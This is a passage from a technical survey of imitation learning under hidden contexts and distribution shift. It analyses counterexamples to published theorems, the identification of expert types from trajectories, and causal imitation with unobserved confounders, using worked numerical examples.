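Without a shift, the loss is zero and Theorem 3 holds. The theorem also holds under a shift that leaves the average optimal value unchanged. If deployment is easier than the expert's situation, so that W(ρ_o) is larger, every matching policy falls short of the optimum by exactly the difference in average optimal value. If deployment is harder, no policy can match the data, because matching would require a value above the optimum.

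The loss is therefore limited when the shift is small, since it is at most the total variation distance between ρ_e and ρ_o multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest w(x). In the example this bound is 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15, which equals the actual loss. If the odds-ratio bound Γ holds, the distance is at most 1 − 1/Γ, so with Γ = 1.2 the loss is at most a sixth of the gap in w. When the reward depends on the context, a small shift does not limit the loss, because a policy and its reversal can match the same data even without a shift.

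Another way to repair the theorem is to have the learner look for a policy that would match the data if contexts followed ρ_e. The learner must know ρ_e, perhaps because the old hospital published the make-up of its patient population, but it doesn't need to know the context of each episode. A policy that matches the data in this way earns the maximum for the expert's mix, so by the lemma it is optimal at deployment under any shift that meets the support condition. In the example, a policy must go to B in both x1 and x1′ to send half of the expert's mix there.

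### Copying the expert's accidents

The same loss appears in earlier work on a learner whose environment differs from the expert's. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a reward that depends only on the state and a learner that matches the expert's state occupancy. Their proof uses the step missing from Theorem 3, which is that the loss equals the difference between the optimal values in the two environments.

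In their example, one action leads from the starting state to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but with probability ε it fails and leads to a bad state that gives −1. The other action always leads to the bad state. Suppose ε is 0.1 for the expert and 0 for the learner. The expert always tries for the good state and reaches it 90% of the time. To match this, the learner has to choose the bad state in 10% of episodes. With γ = 0.5, it earns 0.4 instead of 0.5.

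This is also a problem of hidden contexts. The expert tries the first action only once per episode, so we can describe that action's failure as a context that occurred in 10% of the expert's episodes and never occurs at deployment.

Viano and colleagues prove that the loss is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest absolute reward times the mismatch in dynamics, after rescaling to the values used here. The mismatch is the largest sum of absolute differences between next-state probabilities. It is 2ε in the example, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual loss is 0.1. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the loss in the example is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which would be 20 at γ = 0.95.

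The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. If the opponent acts 10% of the time, the learner can reach the good state in 90% of episodes only by always trying for it. The resulting policy is optimal once the opponent is removed. The learner must know roughly how large the mismatch is, since an opponent that acts too rarely removes only part of the loss. In simulated grids, the method did better than ordinary matching as the expert's environment became noisier, but sometimes slightly worse when that environment had little noise. One would expect this, because the opponent only makes training harder and so suits a learner whose environment is easier than the expert's.

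### Inferring the reward instead of matching

In the counterexample, the learner can find the best policy without knowing ρ_e if it knows that the reward depends only on whether the agent is in B or C. The expert could have gone to C in every context, so it would never have gone to B if C had the higher reward. But the expert went to B in half of its episodes, so the reward in B must be at least as high as in C. Going to B whenever possible is therefore optimal under every reward of this kind that fits the data.

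The records are informative here, but the matching policy does not use this evidence. It goes to B in x1 and to C in x1′, although the agent has the same options in both. This can be optimal only if B and C give the same reward.

A small change to the dynamics removes that information. Context x1 still offers a choice and x2 still leads only to C, but x1′ is replaced by a context x3 that leads only to B. The shares of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the expert, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 at deployment. As before, the expert chooses the action named for the state it reaches.

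An expert for whom B gives a reward of 1 goes to B in x1 and x3, which is half of its episodes. At deployment, x3 alone occurs in half of the episodes, so a policy that matches the data must go to C in x1. Its value is 0.25, the lowest achievable, while the best policy's value is 0.45. A catastrophic policy can therefore match the data perfectly even when the reward is context-free.

Inferring the reward no longer helps, because the data also fit an expert for whom C has reward 1 and whose contexts already followed the deployment distribution during the demonstrations. That expert goes to B only in x3, where it has no choice. Choosing the wrong state in x1 gives a loss of 0.2 under either reward. Tossing a coin there gives a loss of 0.1 under both, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. A context-free reward reduces the ambiguity about the best policy but doesn't always remove it.

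### Rewards that depend slightly on the context

Tennenholtz and colleagues extend their result to rewards that are nearly context-free. Suppose some context-free reward r_0(s,a) differs from the true reward r(s,a,x) by at most ε(x) in context x. Let ε_e and ε_o be the averages of ε(x) under ρ_e and ρ_o. Then every policy in the ambiguity set loses at most ε_e + ε_o at deployment (Theorem 6).

The proof replaces r with r_0 at deployment, which costs at most ε_o. It then uses the match to move to the expert data and replaces r_0 with r again, which costs at most ε_e. This shows that the policy earns at least the expert's average value on its own contexts, minus the two errors. The proof then treats that average as the optimum at deployment, which repeats the mistake in Theorem 3. The corrected bound on the loss is

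W(ρ_o) − W(ρ_e) + ε_e + ε_o,

where W now uses the true reward. The first counterexample also refutes Theorem 6 as printed, since its reward is exactly context-free and both errors are zero.

Without a shift, the printed bound is correct. In one example, the agent chooses between states B and C in two equally likely contexts. In one context, the reward is 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, and in the other these values are swapped. A constant reward of 0.5 in both states is within 0.1 of the true reward, so the bound limits the loss to 0.2. When γ = 0.5, the expert's return is 0.3. The policy that makes the opposite choice in each context also matches the data, but its return is 0.2, so the loss is 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.2.

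The bound can be very loose, because ε(x) also includes differences that no decision can affect. If the reward at every step is 5 higher in one context whatever the agent does, ε is at least 2.5 in one of the contexts, even though this difference doesn't change which policy is best.

### The four-rooms experiment

Tennenholtz and colleagues also tested Theorem 3 in a simulation. An agent moved up, down, left or right on a 15-by-15 grid divided into rooms. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for reaching a mine, and either ended the episode. The positions of the goal, the mine and the walls varied, and the expert saw all of them, but the expert data omitted the walls. The learner saw the walls at deployment. It ran the algorithm that searches for the ambiguity set, once with the same distribution of walls as the expert and once with a shifted one. The distributions of goals and mines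 stayed the same.

The learner did about equally well in both cases, on average over five runs. It has to know where the walls are to cross the grid, but it can see them and learn the dynamics by moving around, so it needs the expert's data only to learn where to go.

The general claim can be false and still be consistent with this result if the shift hardly changed the average optimal value. Walls usually change the route to the goal without making the goal unreachable. If the expert always reaches the goal and never the mine, a policy that matches the data must do the same, so it can fall short of the optimum only by taking longer than necessary.

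To estimate the size of such a loss, suppose the shortest route takes 20 steps in open layouts and 24 in cluttered ones, and γ is 0.95. Reaching the goal is then worth about 0.36 in open layouts and 0.29 in cluttered ones. If open layouts make up half of the expert's episodes but 80% of the learner's, a policy that matches the expert exactly loses about 6% of the optimal value. A loss this small would be hard to see in a plot of five noisy runs.

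The outcome would probably be different if some layouts sealed off the goal. Suppose half of the expert's episodes had such a layout but only a fifth of the learner's did. To match the data, the learner would have to avoid the goal in some episodes where it could reach it, as in the first counterexample. The experiment therefore supports matching when contexts change how the agent reaches a good outcome, but it does not test contexts that make a good outcome unreachable.

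### When no policy can match the data

The ambiguity set can also be empty, and Theorem 3 then holds but is of no use. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from records without actions, warns that a learner with different dynamics may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions and recommends first identifying which ones are feasible.

When the expert and the learner each have a single environment, the learner can almost never match the expert's state-action occupancy. Viano and colleagues note that this occupancy determines the policy, so the learner would have to copy the expert's policy exactly. Under different dynamics, the same policy generally leads to different states, unless the dynamics differ only for actions the expert never takes. Averaging over several contexts makes matching easier, because the marginal occupancy determines only a blend of the per-context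 policies.

Matching states alone is less demanding, and Viano and colleagues give a rank test for whether it is possible. The test checks whether certain linear equations in the action probabilities have a solution, but it allows negative probabilities. Suppose an action always leads to the good state for the expert but only 70% of the time for the learner, and the learner's other action never leads there. To match an expert who always takes the first action, the learner would have to choose it with probability 10/7 and the other with probability −3/7. These numbers solve the equations, so the learner passes the test even though no match exists. A linear programme that also requires non-negative probabilities gives the right answer, and it extends to several contexts if its unknowns are the occupancies in each context.

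In practice, algorithms minimise the mismatch and return a policy even when no exact match exists. In the second counterexample, 50% of episodes at deployment lead to B whatever the agent does, 10% lead to C, and the agent can choose in the other 40%, so any policy goes to B in 50% to 90% of episodes. The table shows which policy minimises the mismatch for different expert data when the reward for B is 1, γ is 0.5 and stochastic policies are allowed.

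| Expert's episodes going to B | Learner's episodes going to B | Exact match? | Learner's value (best possible: 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.35 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.45 |
| 95% | 90% | No | 0.45 |

The size of the mismatch predicts the learner's performance poorly. The learner does as badly as possible in the second row even though the match is perfect, and it does as well as possible in the last row despite a mismatch. The learner's value depends on how often the expert reached the good state, which depends on how often the expert's contexts allowed it. Restricting the data to feasible transitions, as the survey suggests, would not help in the second row, because every transition in the data is feasible.

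If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the remaining mismatch is δ in total variation distance, the learner's value is within δ of W(ρ_e), so its loss is at most W(ρ_o) − W(ρ_e) + δ. When the reward depends only on the state, as it does here, δ can be the mismatch in states alone. In the last row, the learner's occupancies of B and C are 0.45 and 0.05, and the expert's are 0.475 and 0.025, so δ is 0.025. The bound is 0.45 − 0.475 + 0.025 = 0, which confirms that the policy is optimal. The learner usually can't calculate the bound because W depends on the unknown reward.

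The choice of what to match can matter even when every context is equally easy. Suppose action b leads to state B and action c to state C in context x1, and the two are swapped in x2. B gives a reward of 1 in both contexts, and each later state has only one action. The expert always reaches B, and because 90% of its episodes are in x1, it takes b in 90% of them. At deployment only 10% of episodes are in x1, so a policy that always reaches B would have to take b in only 10% of episodes and could not match the expert's 90%.

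The best policy, which takes b in 10% of episodes, has a mismatch of 0.4. A policy that always takes b in x1 and takes it with probability 8/9 in x2 has the same mismatch, because it reproduces the expert's actions but reaches B in only 20% of episodes. No policy has a smaller mismatch, so a learner that minimises the mismatch in state-action pairs could return either policy, although their values are 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, it can match the states alone, and then only the best policy matches the expert's states.

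## What whole trajectories reveal about hidden contexts

Even when the contexts are missing, whole trajectories show which actions occurred in the same episode, which marginal occupancy does not. They often reveal the policies the expert uses across contexts, but they are less informative about which policy belongs to which context.

### Two choices in one episode

The two doctors discussed earlier have the same marginal occupancy, but one is guided by a hidden context and the other by a coin toss. Suppose each patient makes two visits and receives treatment B or C at each. In the hidden-context model, the context is equally likely to be x1, where the expert gives B twice, or x2, where they give C twice.

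| | BB | BC | CB | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context fixes the choice | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss at each visit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With γ = 0.5, the two visits have weights 1/2 and 1/4, so each treatment has a marginal occupancy of 3/8 in both models. Only the coin-toss model can produce an episode with both treatments.

More generally, let p_x be the probability that the expert gives B in context x. If each choice depends only on the current state and the context, the two choices are independent within a context. The probability of BB is then the average of p_x², and the probability of B at one visit is the average of p_x. Hence

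Pr(BB) − Pr(B)² = the variance of p_x across contexts.

In the coin-toss model this is zero, so the expert must behave identically in every context. In the other model it is 1/4, the largest possible value, which requires every p_x to be 0 or 1.

The same calculation separates the two entropy-regularised experts that we could not tell apart from a single choice when x1 had probability 0.9. The expert who gives B with probability 0.80 in both contexts produces BB in 64% of episodes, while the one who gives B with probability 0.85 in x1 and 0.35 in x2 produces BB in about 66%.

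Habit can produce the same trajectories as a hidden context. An expert who tosses a coin at the first visit and then repeats the same treatment also produces only BB and CC. The model excludes this expert if the state does not include the previous treatment. If the state includes it, repeating a treatment is an ordinary policy, and longer episodes would not distinguish habit from a hidden context, because both explanations predict the same treatment at every visit.

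### Splitting the episodes into types

A type is the set of all episodes that share a hidden context, whether or not that context is known. Two visits may show that several types exist without determining what the expert does in each.

| | Types of equal size, with p = 0.9 and 0.3 | 80% with p = 0.75, 20% with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(B) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Pr(BB) | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Pr(BBB) | 0.378 | 0.338 |

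A third visit separates these models and is enough to recover any two types. Both values of p solve some quadratic equation p² = c₁p + c₀. Averaging this equation over the types gives 0.45 = 0.6c₁ + c₀, and multiplying it by p before averaging gives 0.378 = 0.45c₁ + 0.6c₀. Solving these gives c₁ = 1.2 and c₀ = −0.27, so the two values of p are 0.9 and 0.3. Since the average is 0.6, each type makes up half of the episodes. With K types there are 2K − 1 unknowns, and 2K − 1 visits to the same state determine them.

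Fewer observations may be enough if the state varies. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) proves that three periods can suffice when transitions are the same for every type. The observed variables must take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in them must affect the types' choices differently enough. If the next observation also depends on the previous choice, the result requires six periods.

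The six-period argument uses episodes with the same state-action pair in periods 1, 3 and 5. Within a type, the observations in periods 2, 4 and 6 are then independent, so they work like three separate visits. However, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each pair, and this doesn't by itself match the types across pairs. Suppose the types give B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 in one state, and 0.8 and 0.1 in another. The calculation doesn't show whether the type with 0.9 in the first state has 0.8 or 0.1 in the second.

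Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, point out this gap and close it by using sequences that pass from one state to another. They need only four consecutive observations, under three conditions, which apply here if each observation is a state-action pair:

- After any given pair, the types' distributions over the next pair are linearly independent.
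- The types differ in how likely they are to return to each pair by particular routes.
- Some pair is connected to every other pair by a route that all types sometimes take.

Under these conditions, the analyst can identify each type's starting distribution, transition probabilities and share of the episodes. With two states and two actions, there are four state-action pairs, so four observations can distinguish up to four types, and six observations up to sixteen. The analyst can check the first condition from the data, and the same calculation gives the number of types.

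An exactly optimal expert may not meet the first condition. In the BB and CC records, only one type receives B, so we cannot compare the types by what follows B. Habit also fits these records as well as a hidden context does.

Learning during an episode creates a different problem. If a doctor discovers how a patient responds to a drug, later choices depend on the whole history, not just the current state. *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning* (Bunting, Diegert and Maurel, 2024) allows for this, but its data include outcomes as well as choices, and its main result assumes that outcome shocks and the initially unknown traits are normally distributed.

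Sometimes no amount of data can separate the types. If each episode visits each of two states once, with two actions available in each, the probabilities of the four possible action sequences give only three independent numbers, but a model with two types has five unknowns: one type's share and four action probabilities.

A learner may be able to act well even when the underlying model is unidentifiable. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) shows this for hidden contexts that affect only the reward. The learner explores and observes rewards, but never sees the context. With M contexts, correlations among up to 2M − 1 rewards from the same episode are enough to find a near-optimal policy. This learner never has to match a type to a context, whereas a learner who sees the context at deployment must do so.

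### Naming the context behind each type

In the two-visit example, the split shows that the expert gives B twice to half of the patients and C twice to the other half. To treat an x1 patient at deployment, the learner still has to know which treatment the expert gave to x1 patients.

If the dynamics and starting states do not depend on the context and ρ_e is unknown, the context labels can be swapped without changing the data. The relabelled experts of Theorem 2 then have the same distribution over whole trajectories, not just the same marginal occupancy. A reward that favours B in x1 and C in x2 therefore fits the demonstrations as well as one that favours C in x1 and B in x2. Splitting the episodes perfectly by context does not resolve this, because it does not show which group belongs to which context.

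If the types differ in size, knowing the expert's context distribution ρ_e can show which context each type had. If 90% of the expert's patients had context x1 and 90% of episodes are BB, the BB patients must be the x1 patients. Drawing this conclusion from a single visit required assuming a deterministic expert, but with two visits that assumption is unnecessary. The stochastic policy that produced B in 90% of single visits (B with probability 8/9 in x1 and always in x2) would produce BB in only 81% of two-visit episodes.

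Differences in the dynamics can identify which context is which without any knowledge of ρ_e. In the three-state example, suppose that action c leads to B instead of C in 20% of attempts in context x2, but always works in x1. The learner can discover these failure rates at deployment. If a fifth of the recorded c actions lead to B, the expert must have taken c in x2, because under the reversal the expert takes c only in x1, where it always works. Even 50 recorded c actions are strong evidence, since the chance that all of them would succeed in x2 is about 1 in 70,000.

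Marginal occupancy is enough to detect the slip if the slip changes how much time the agent spends in some state. It is not enough if b also slips, only in x1 and as often as c does, because the effects of the two kinds of slip then cancel out. The table assumes equally likely contexts and γ = 0.5.

| | Expert | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Only c slips: occupancy of (B,b) and (C,c) | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
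| Both slip: occupancy of (B,b) and (C,c) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Both slip: share of actions at A that slip | 20% | 0% |

Records of single transitions are enough to detect the slips in the last row. Whole trajectories are more useful if the expert makes other decisions later in the episode, because a slip at A also identifies the context of those decisions.

In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) split trajectories by such differences in dynamics. Their method estimates how each trajectory's transitions behave, groups similar trajectories, and then estimates the dynamics of each group. The learner could then match each group to a context by comparing these estimates with the dynamics it measures in each context at deployment.

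The guarantee requires every two types to have different transition probabilities after some state-action pair that both visit regularly. With K types and n states, about K²n trajectories are enough to sort all of them correctly, if each is about K^(3/2) times as long as the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. These figures omit logarithms and constants that depend on how much the types differ. In a gridworld with two types, the method sorted 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for the standard alternative, expectation-maximisation from a random start.

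The guarantee doesn't cover the slip at A, because the agent visits A only once per episode. It also doesn't cover types that differ only in the expert's policy. The BB and CC episodes are a counterexample to Kausik and colleagues' claim that types with the same visible transitions cannot be told apart. Their algorithm can detect some differences in policy, because it also compares how often trajectories visit each state-action pair.

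### Reconstructing the context of a single episode

The learner can name a whole group of episodes without being able to name each one separately. Tennenholtz and colleagues sketch a condition for naming single episodes when the odds-ratio bound Γ limits the shift. For a candidate policy, let Pr_o(x|h) be the probability of context x at deployment, given trajectory h. The condition is that for every policy in their enlarged ambiguity set and every trajectory, some context satisfies

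Pr_o(x|h) ≥ min{ (1−ε)(ρ_o(x) + Γ(1−ρ_o(x))), 1 }.

They conclude that this context also has probability at least 1 − ε given h in the expert data. The factor containing Γ allows for the possibility that the context was rarer in those data.

The derivation omits the effect of a shift on how common the trajectory is. Suppose there is only one action, and x1 makes up 99% of episodes at deployment but 90% in the expert data, so Γ = 11. One trajectory occurs in every x2 episode and in 8% of x1 episodes, and all other trajectories occur only in x1. With ε = 0.2, the threshold for x1 is 0.8 · 1.1 = 0.88. At deployment, the probability of x1 given this trajectory is 0.0792/0.0892, or about 0.89, so the condition holds. In the expert data, it is 0.072/0.172, or about 0.42, well below the 0.8 that the condition is supposed to guarantee.

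Bayes' rule gives a correct version. With two contexts, the shift changes the odds between them by at most a factor of Γ. If a context has probability p given a trajectory at deployment, its probability given the same trajectory in the expert data is at least p/(p + Γ(1−p)). With more contexts, replacing Γ with Γ² gives a safe bound.

A second problem is that the condition allows the identified context to depend on the candidate policy. When the two contexts are equally likely and Γ is barely above 1, the ambiguity set in the two-visit example contains the expert's policy and its reversal. A BB episode must come from x1 under the expert's policy but from x2 under the reversal. The condition holds because each policy determines the context with certainty, but the learner still doesn't know which context is right. To be useful, the condition must require the identified context to be the same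 under every candidate policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave further analysis to future work.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) studies conditions on the dynamics that avoid both problems. A latent MDP is N-step decodable if any sequence of N states, with the actions between them, is possible in at most one context. Observing such a sequence therefore identifies the context with certainty, whatever the policy or the shift.

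Strong separation is a condition that doesn't require certainty. It requires any two contexts' next-state distributions to differ by at least δ in total variation distance after every state and action. Chen and colleagues show that on the order of log(L/ε)/δ² steps are then enough to recover one of L contexts with error probability at most ε. With two contexts, the learner can choose the one under which the recorded transitions are more likely. After m transitions, the chance of choosing wrongly is at most exp(−δ²m/2). An error of 1% therefore requires at most 37 transitions when δ = 0.5, and 922 when δ = 0.1. A shift in how common the contexts are doesn't affect these figures because the comparison doesn't use those frequencies.

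Strong separation is demanding because the contexts must differ everywhere. In the slip example, B and C behave the same way in both contexts, so watching the agent there for longer adds no evidence about the context.

### When averaging over contexts reverses the reward

Ignoring the contexts can produce a wrong reward even when the true reward doesn't depend on them. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with four states, numbered 0 to 3. From state 0, "left" leads to state 1 and "right" leads to state 2. In context x1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. In context x2, state 2 still leads to state 3, but state 1 leads back to state 0.

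Suppose states 0 to 3 have rewards 0, 1, 0.5 and 2, γ = 0.5, and the episode ends after state 3. Counting from the first step after the choice, the two actions have these values if the expert acts optimally afterwards:

| Context | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| x2 | 1.375 | 1.500 |

The expert goes left in context x1 and right in context x2. If 80% of episodes have context x2, the expert visits state 2 four times as often as state 1. The simplest method that averages over contexts sets each state's reward in proportion to how often the expert visits it, so it gives state 2 a higher reward than state 1, even though state 1's true reward is higher.

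Treating the contexts separately corrects the mistake. In x1, both actions lead to state 3 after one more step, so the expert's preference for left shows that state 1 has a higher reward than state 2. In x2, the expert gives up the higher reward of state 1 to reach state 3 instead of returning to state 0, so state 3 must have a higher reward than state 0.

In this example, we can also use the trajectories to tell which context each episode has. An episode that goes left and then reaches state 3 must have context x1. An episode that goes right could have either context based on its transitions alone. But a deterministic expert who goes left in x1 always goes left there, so the episodes that go right must have context x2.

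Vuorio and colleagues tested a similar problem in which one context had probability 0.9. The learned reward produced a policy as good as one trained on the true reward when their method accounted for the hidden context, but a worse policy when it ignored the context. In these experiments, they gave the method the correct probability of each context for every trajectory, so the results show that separating the contexts matters, but not that an algorithm could have found them from the data.

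Pooling can also make identical policies look different. Suppose doctors at two hospitals give B with probability 0.9 in x1 and 0.3 in x2. If half of the first hospital's patients and 80% of the second's are in x1, the pooled frequencies of B are 0.60 and 0.78. An analyst might treat the hospitals as two environments and try to infer a shared reward from this difference, although the difference comes only from the mix of patients. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, warn about the same mistake in studies of competing firms, where analysts often compare regions or periods that contain different kinds of market.

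### What remains unknown within a named type

Labelling the types gives the expert's policy in each context, at least in the states the expert visits. If rewards can differ between types, the policy of an entropy-regularised expert still determines each type's reward only up to one free number per state. Rare types are also harder to measure, as Liu and Lin point out, since a type that makes up 5% of 2,000 episodes supplies only 100 of them.

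A context-free reward leaves less freedom in choosing a reward that fits the demonstrations, because types with different dynamics then act as separate environments for the same reward. In the earlier three-state example, where only c slips and only in x2, suppose an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 has log-odds of b over c of 1.0 in x1 and 0.8 in x2. If D is the value of state B minus that of state C, the log-odds in x1 equal r(A,b) − r(A,c) + 0.5D. In x2 the last term is 0.4D, because c leads to B a fifth of the time. Subtracting gives 0.1D = 0.2, so D = 2, and the immediate rewards of b and c at A are equal.

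Even then, two quantities remain undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward. The other is an amount added to both rewards at A, which doesn't affect behaviour because every episode starts at A and never returns there.

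## When the learner cannot see the context either

Suppose an expert sees which side of a fair coin is up, names it, and earns 1 for a right answer. The expert always earns 1, and the recorded answers are half "heads" and half "tails". A learner who can't see the coin and copies these frequencies earns only 1/2 on average. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, opens with a version of this game.

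Until now the learner saw the context at deployment and could aim for the expert's policy. A learner who never sees x can't follow π_e(a|s,x), even if it knows that policy exactly. It should instead aim for the best policy that uses only what it can see, judged by its value averaged over ρ_o. In the coin game every such policy earns 1/2, so no learning method can do better.

Copying the expert's action frequencies often misses even this lower target. If the coin shows heads 70% of the time, a learner who says "heads" 70% of the time earns 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58, while one who always says "heads" earns 0.70. Bo and Ghassami's target, the action the expert would take most often, is also "heads". But suppose a right answer of "tails" earns 10 instead of 1. The expert behaves as before, yet always saying "tails" now earns 3. Demonstrations from an exactly optimal expert therefore don't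 identify the best policy for a learner who can't see the context, because they don't show how much the reward differs between actions in each context.

### A test for when copying works

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) work out when a learner can match an expert despite seeing less. They describe the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means one variable directly affects another. The expert's performance is imitable if, in every model that fits the diagram, the recorded data determine a policy that uses only variables the learner sees and gives the reward the same distribution as the expert's policy does.

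Their test is whether, once the arrows that leave the action are deleted, some set Z of variables, all visible to the learner, blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. Using a variable on a path normally blocks that path, but a variable with arrows pointing into it from both sides blocks the path until the learner uses it.

If such a set exists, the learner matches the expert by copying the action frequencies P(a|z). Among cases with the same z, the expert's choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the reward, so drawing the action at random with the same frequencies does not change the distribution of rewards. If no such set exists, no policy can match the expert in every model that fits the diagram.

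Their example uses drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings show the cars' speeds and positions, z, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see.

| | Diagram that fails | Diagram that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows into the driver's action | from z and the tail light | from z and the tail light |
| Arrows into the reward | from z, the action and the tail light | from z and the action |
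| Path that z leaves open | action ← tail light → reward | none |
| Result of copying P(a\|z) | earns 0.5 in one model where the driver earns 1 | matches the driver |

A hidden context that affects the expert's action and also affects the reward, directly or through the dynamics, creates the same open path, action ← x → reward. Exact imitation is therefore not guaranteed in most contextual MDPs where the hidden context matters.

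Using more variables can make imitation worse. In another driving example, the reward doesn't depend on the tail light, and the recordings also show whether a car on the left brakes. Both the tail light and the weather affect that braking, and the weather also affects the reward. Using the braking opens a path from the action to the reward through the tail light and the weather. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a learner that used only z reproduced the driver's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total absolute difference of 0.002. Adding the braking raised the difference to 0.29.

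Even when the test fails, imitation may still be possible for a particular dataset. If the expert always took the same action, copying that action works whatever the diagram. Zhang and colleagues also give a less obvious case, in which the expert varies its actions and succeeds 82% of the time, and the learner can infer from the data that one fixed action would succeed equally often.

### The test in long tasks

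*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to several actions, each with its own set of variables. The test starts at the last action and works backwards. With a thousand steps, the diagram and the sets become too large to handle. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) therefore solves a short version of the problem and reuses its answer in a sliding window. It proves that this is valid if influences, including hidden ones, reach back only a fixed number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

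They tested the method on simulated robots in mazes. A four-legged "ant" walked through wind, and the learner saw the reading of a wind-disturbed compass instead of the robot's true orientation. A humanoid walked through tremors, and the learner saw a vibration sensor's reading instead of the robot's true velocity. The causal methods ignored the disturbed sensor. After training, the distribution of wind or tremors changed. The table gives success rates for behaviour cloning and for SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods that also learn from the robot's own attempts.

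| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The ant results are clear, since all four methods that used the compass failed every time. The large humanoid maze shows little difference between the methods, because even the expert rarely succeeded. Before the wind or tremors changed, learners that used the disturbed sensor did about as well as the others and sometimes better, so testing them under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

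Tagor and colleagues had to know the causal diagram in advance. They also acknowledge that hiding the ant's orientation breaks the condition for exact imitation. The guarantee therefore did not apply, and the good results show only that an approximation can work.

### Bounding what the data leave open

Ruan and colleagues ask what a learner can guarantee when it cannot rule out hidden influences on the expert. Their hidden variable takes an independent value at every step, so the learner cannot infer anything about its current value from past steps. The learner uses a policy π(a|s).

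The data still limit what an action can do. Suppose doctors give a drug at 80% of visits, and 90% of the patients who receive it recover. If every patient received it, at least 0.8 · 0.9 = 72% would recover. The other 20% of patients might all recover or all fail to, so the rate could be as high as 92%. In general, let p be the expert's frequency of action a in state s, and q the recorded frequency of next state s' after that action. Then

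p q ≤ P(s'|s,a) ≤ p q + 1 − p.

The same bounds hold for an expected reward between 0 and 1, with q as its recorded average. The learner's guarantees depend on what the hidden variable affects besides the expert's action.

| | Reward unaffected | Reward affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Next state unaffected** | Standard imitation methods apply | Guarantee if the worst-case gap is at most zero |
| **Next state affected** | Guarantee if the worst-case gap is at most zero | No guarantee possible |

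For the bottom-right cell, Ruan and colleagues prove that some model fits the data and makes every learner policy worse than the expert. When there is only one decision, the proof sets an action's reward to zero whenever the expert did not take that action. If the expert takes action a with frequency p(a) and gets average reward q(a) from it, the expert's value is Σ_a p(a)q(a). A learner that takes action a with probability π(a) has value Σ_a π(a)p(a)q(a), which is smaller because no policy can give every action probability 1.

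In the two cells with a conditional guarantee, the learner picks the policy with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert over all models within the bounds. If that gap is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert. The gap is positive whenever an optimal expert gains from the hidden information, because that expert gets more reward than any policy without it. In the coin game, where the hidden information affects only the reward, the gap is 1/2. The guarantee can apply if the expert makes poor use of what it sees and the learner has enough prior knowledge about the reward.

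The policy may still be useful without the guarantee. In a driving simulation where the expert knew how slippery the road was, it achieved higher reward than policies learned by behaviour cloning and a standard occupancy-matching method. It also did best in a treatment simulation based on intensive-care records.

### Letting history stand in for the context

When the context stays fixed for a whole episode, a learner can use what it observes early on to infer the context. Suppose the coin stays the same throughout an episode and the learner finds out after each answer whether it was right. The learner then knows the coin after one answer. With γ = 0.5, it earns 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75, and its average reward per step approaches 1 as the episode gets longer.

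Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study this long-run average, which ignores early mistakes. They need two conditions:

- A long enough history reveals what matters about the context. For every function of state, action and context that could be the expert's Q, some function of history and action approaches it on average, whichever policy produced the history.
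- Some history-based policy available to the learner has a mismatch with the expert that shrinks to zero over time.

Their main result covers two kinds of learner that practise in the environment during training. The first kind tries to match the expert's rewards there, and its long-run loss per step is at most the mismatch that remains late in the episode. The second kind learns from an expert who labels the situations it reaches, and its loss per step is at most that mismatch times H. Here H is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Under the two conditions, both kinds of learner can therefore match the expert in the long run.

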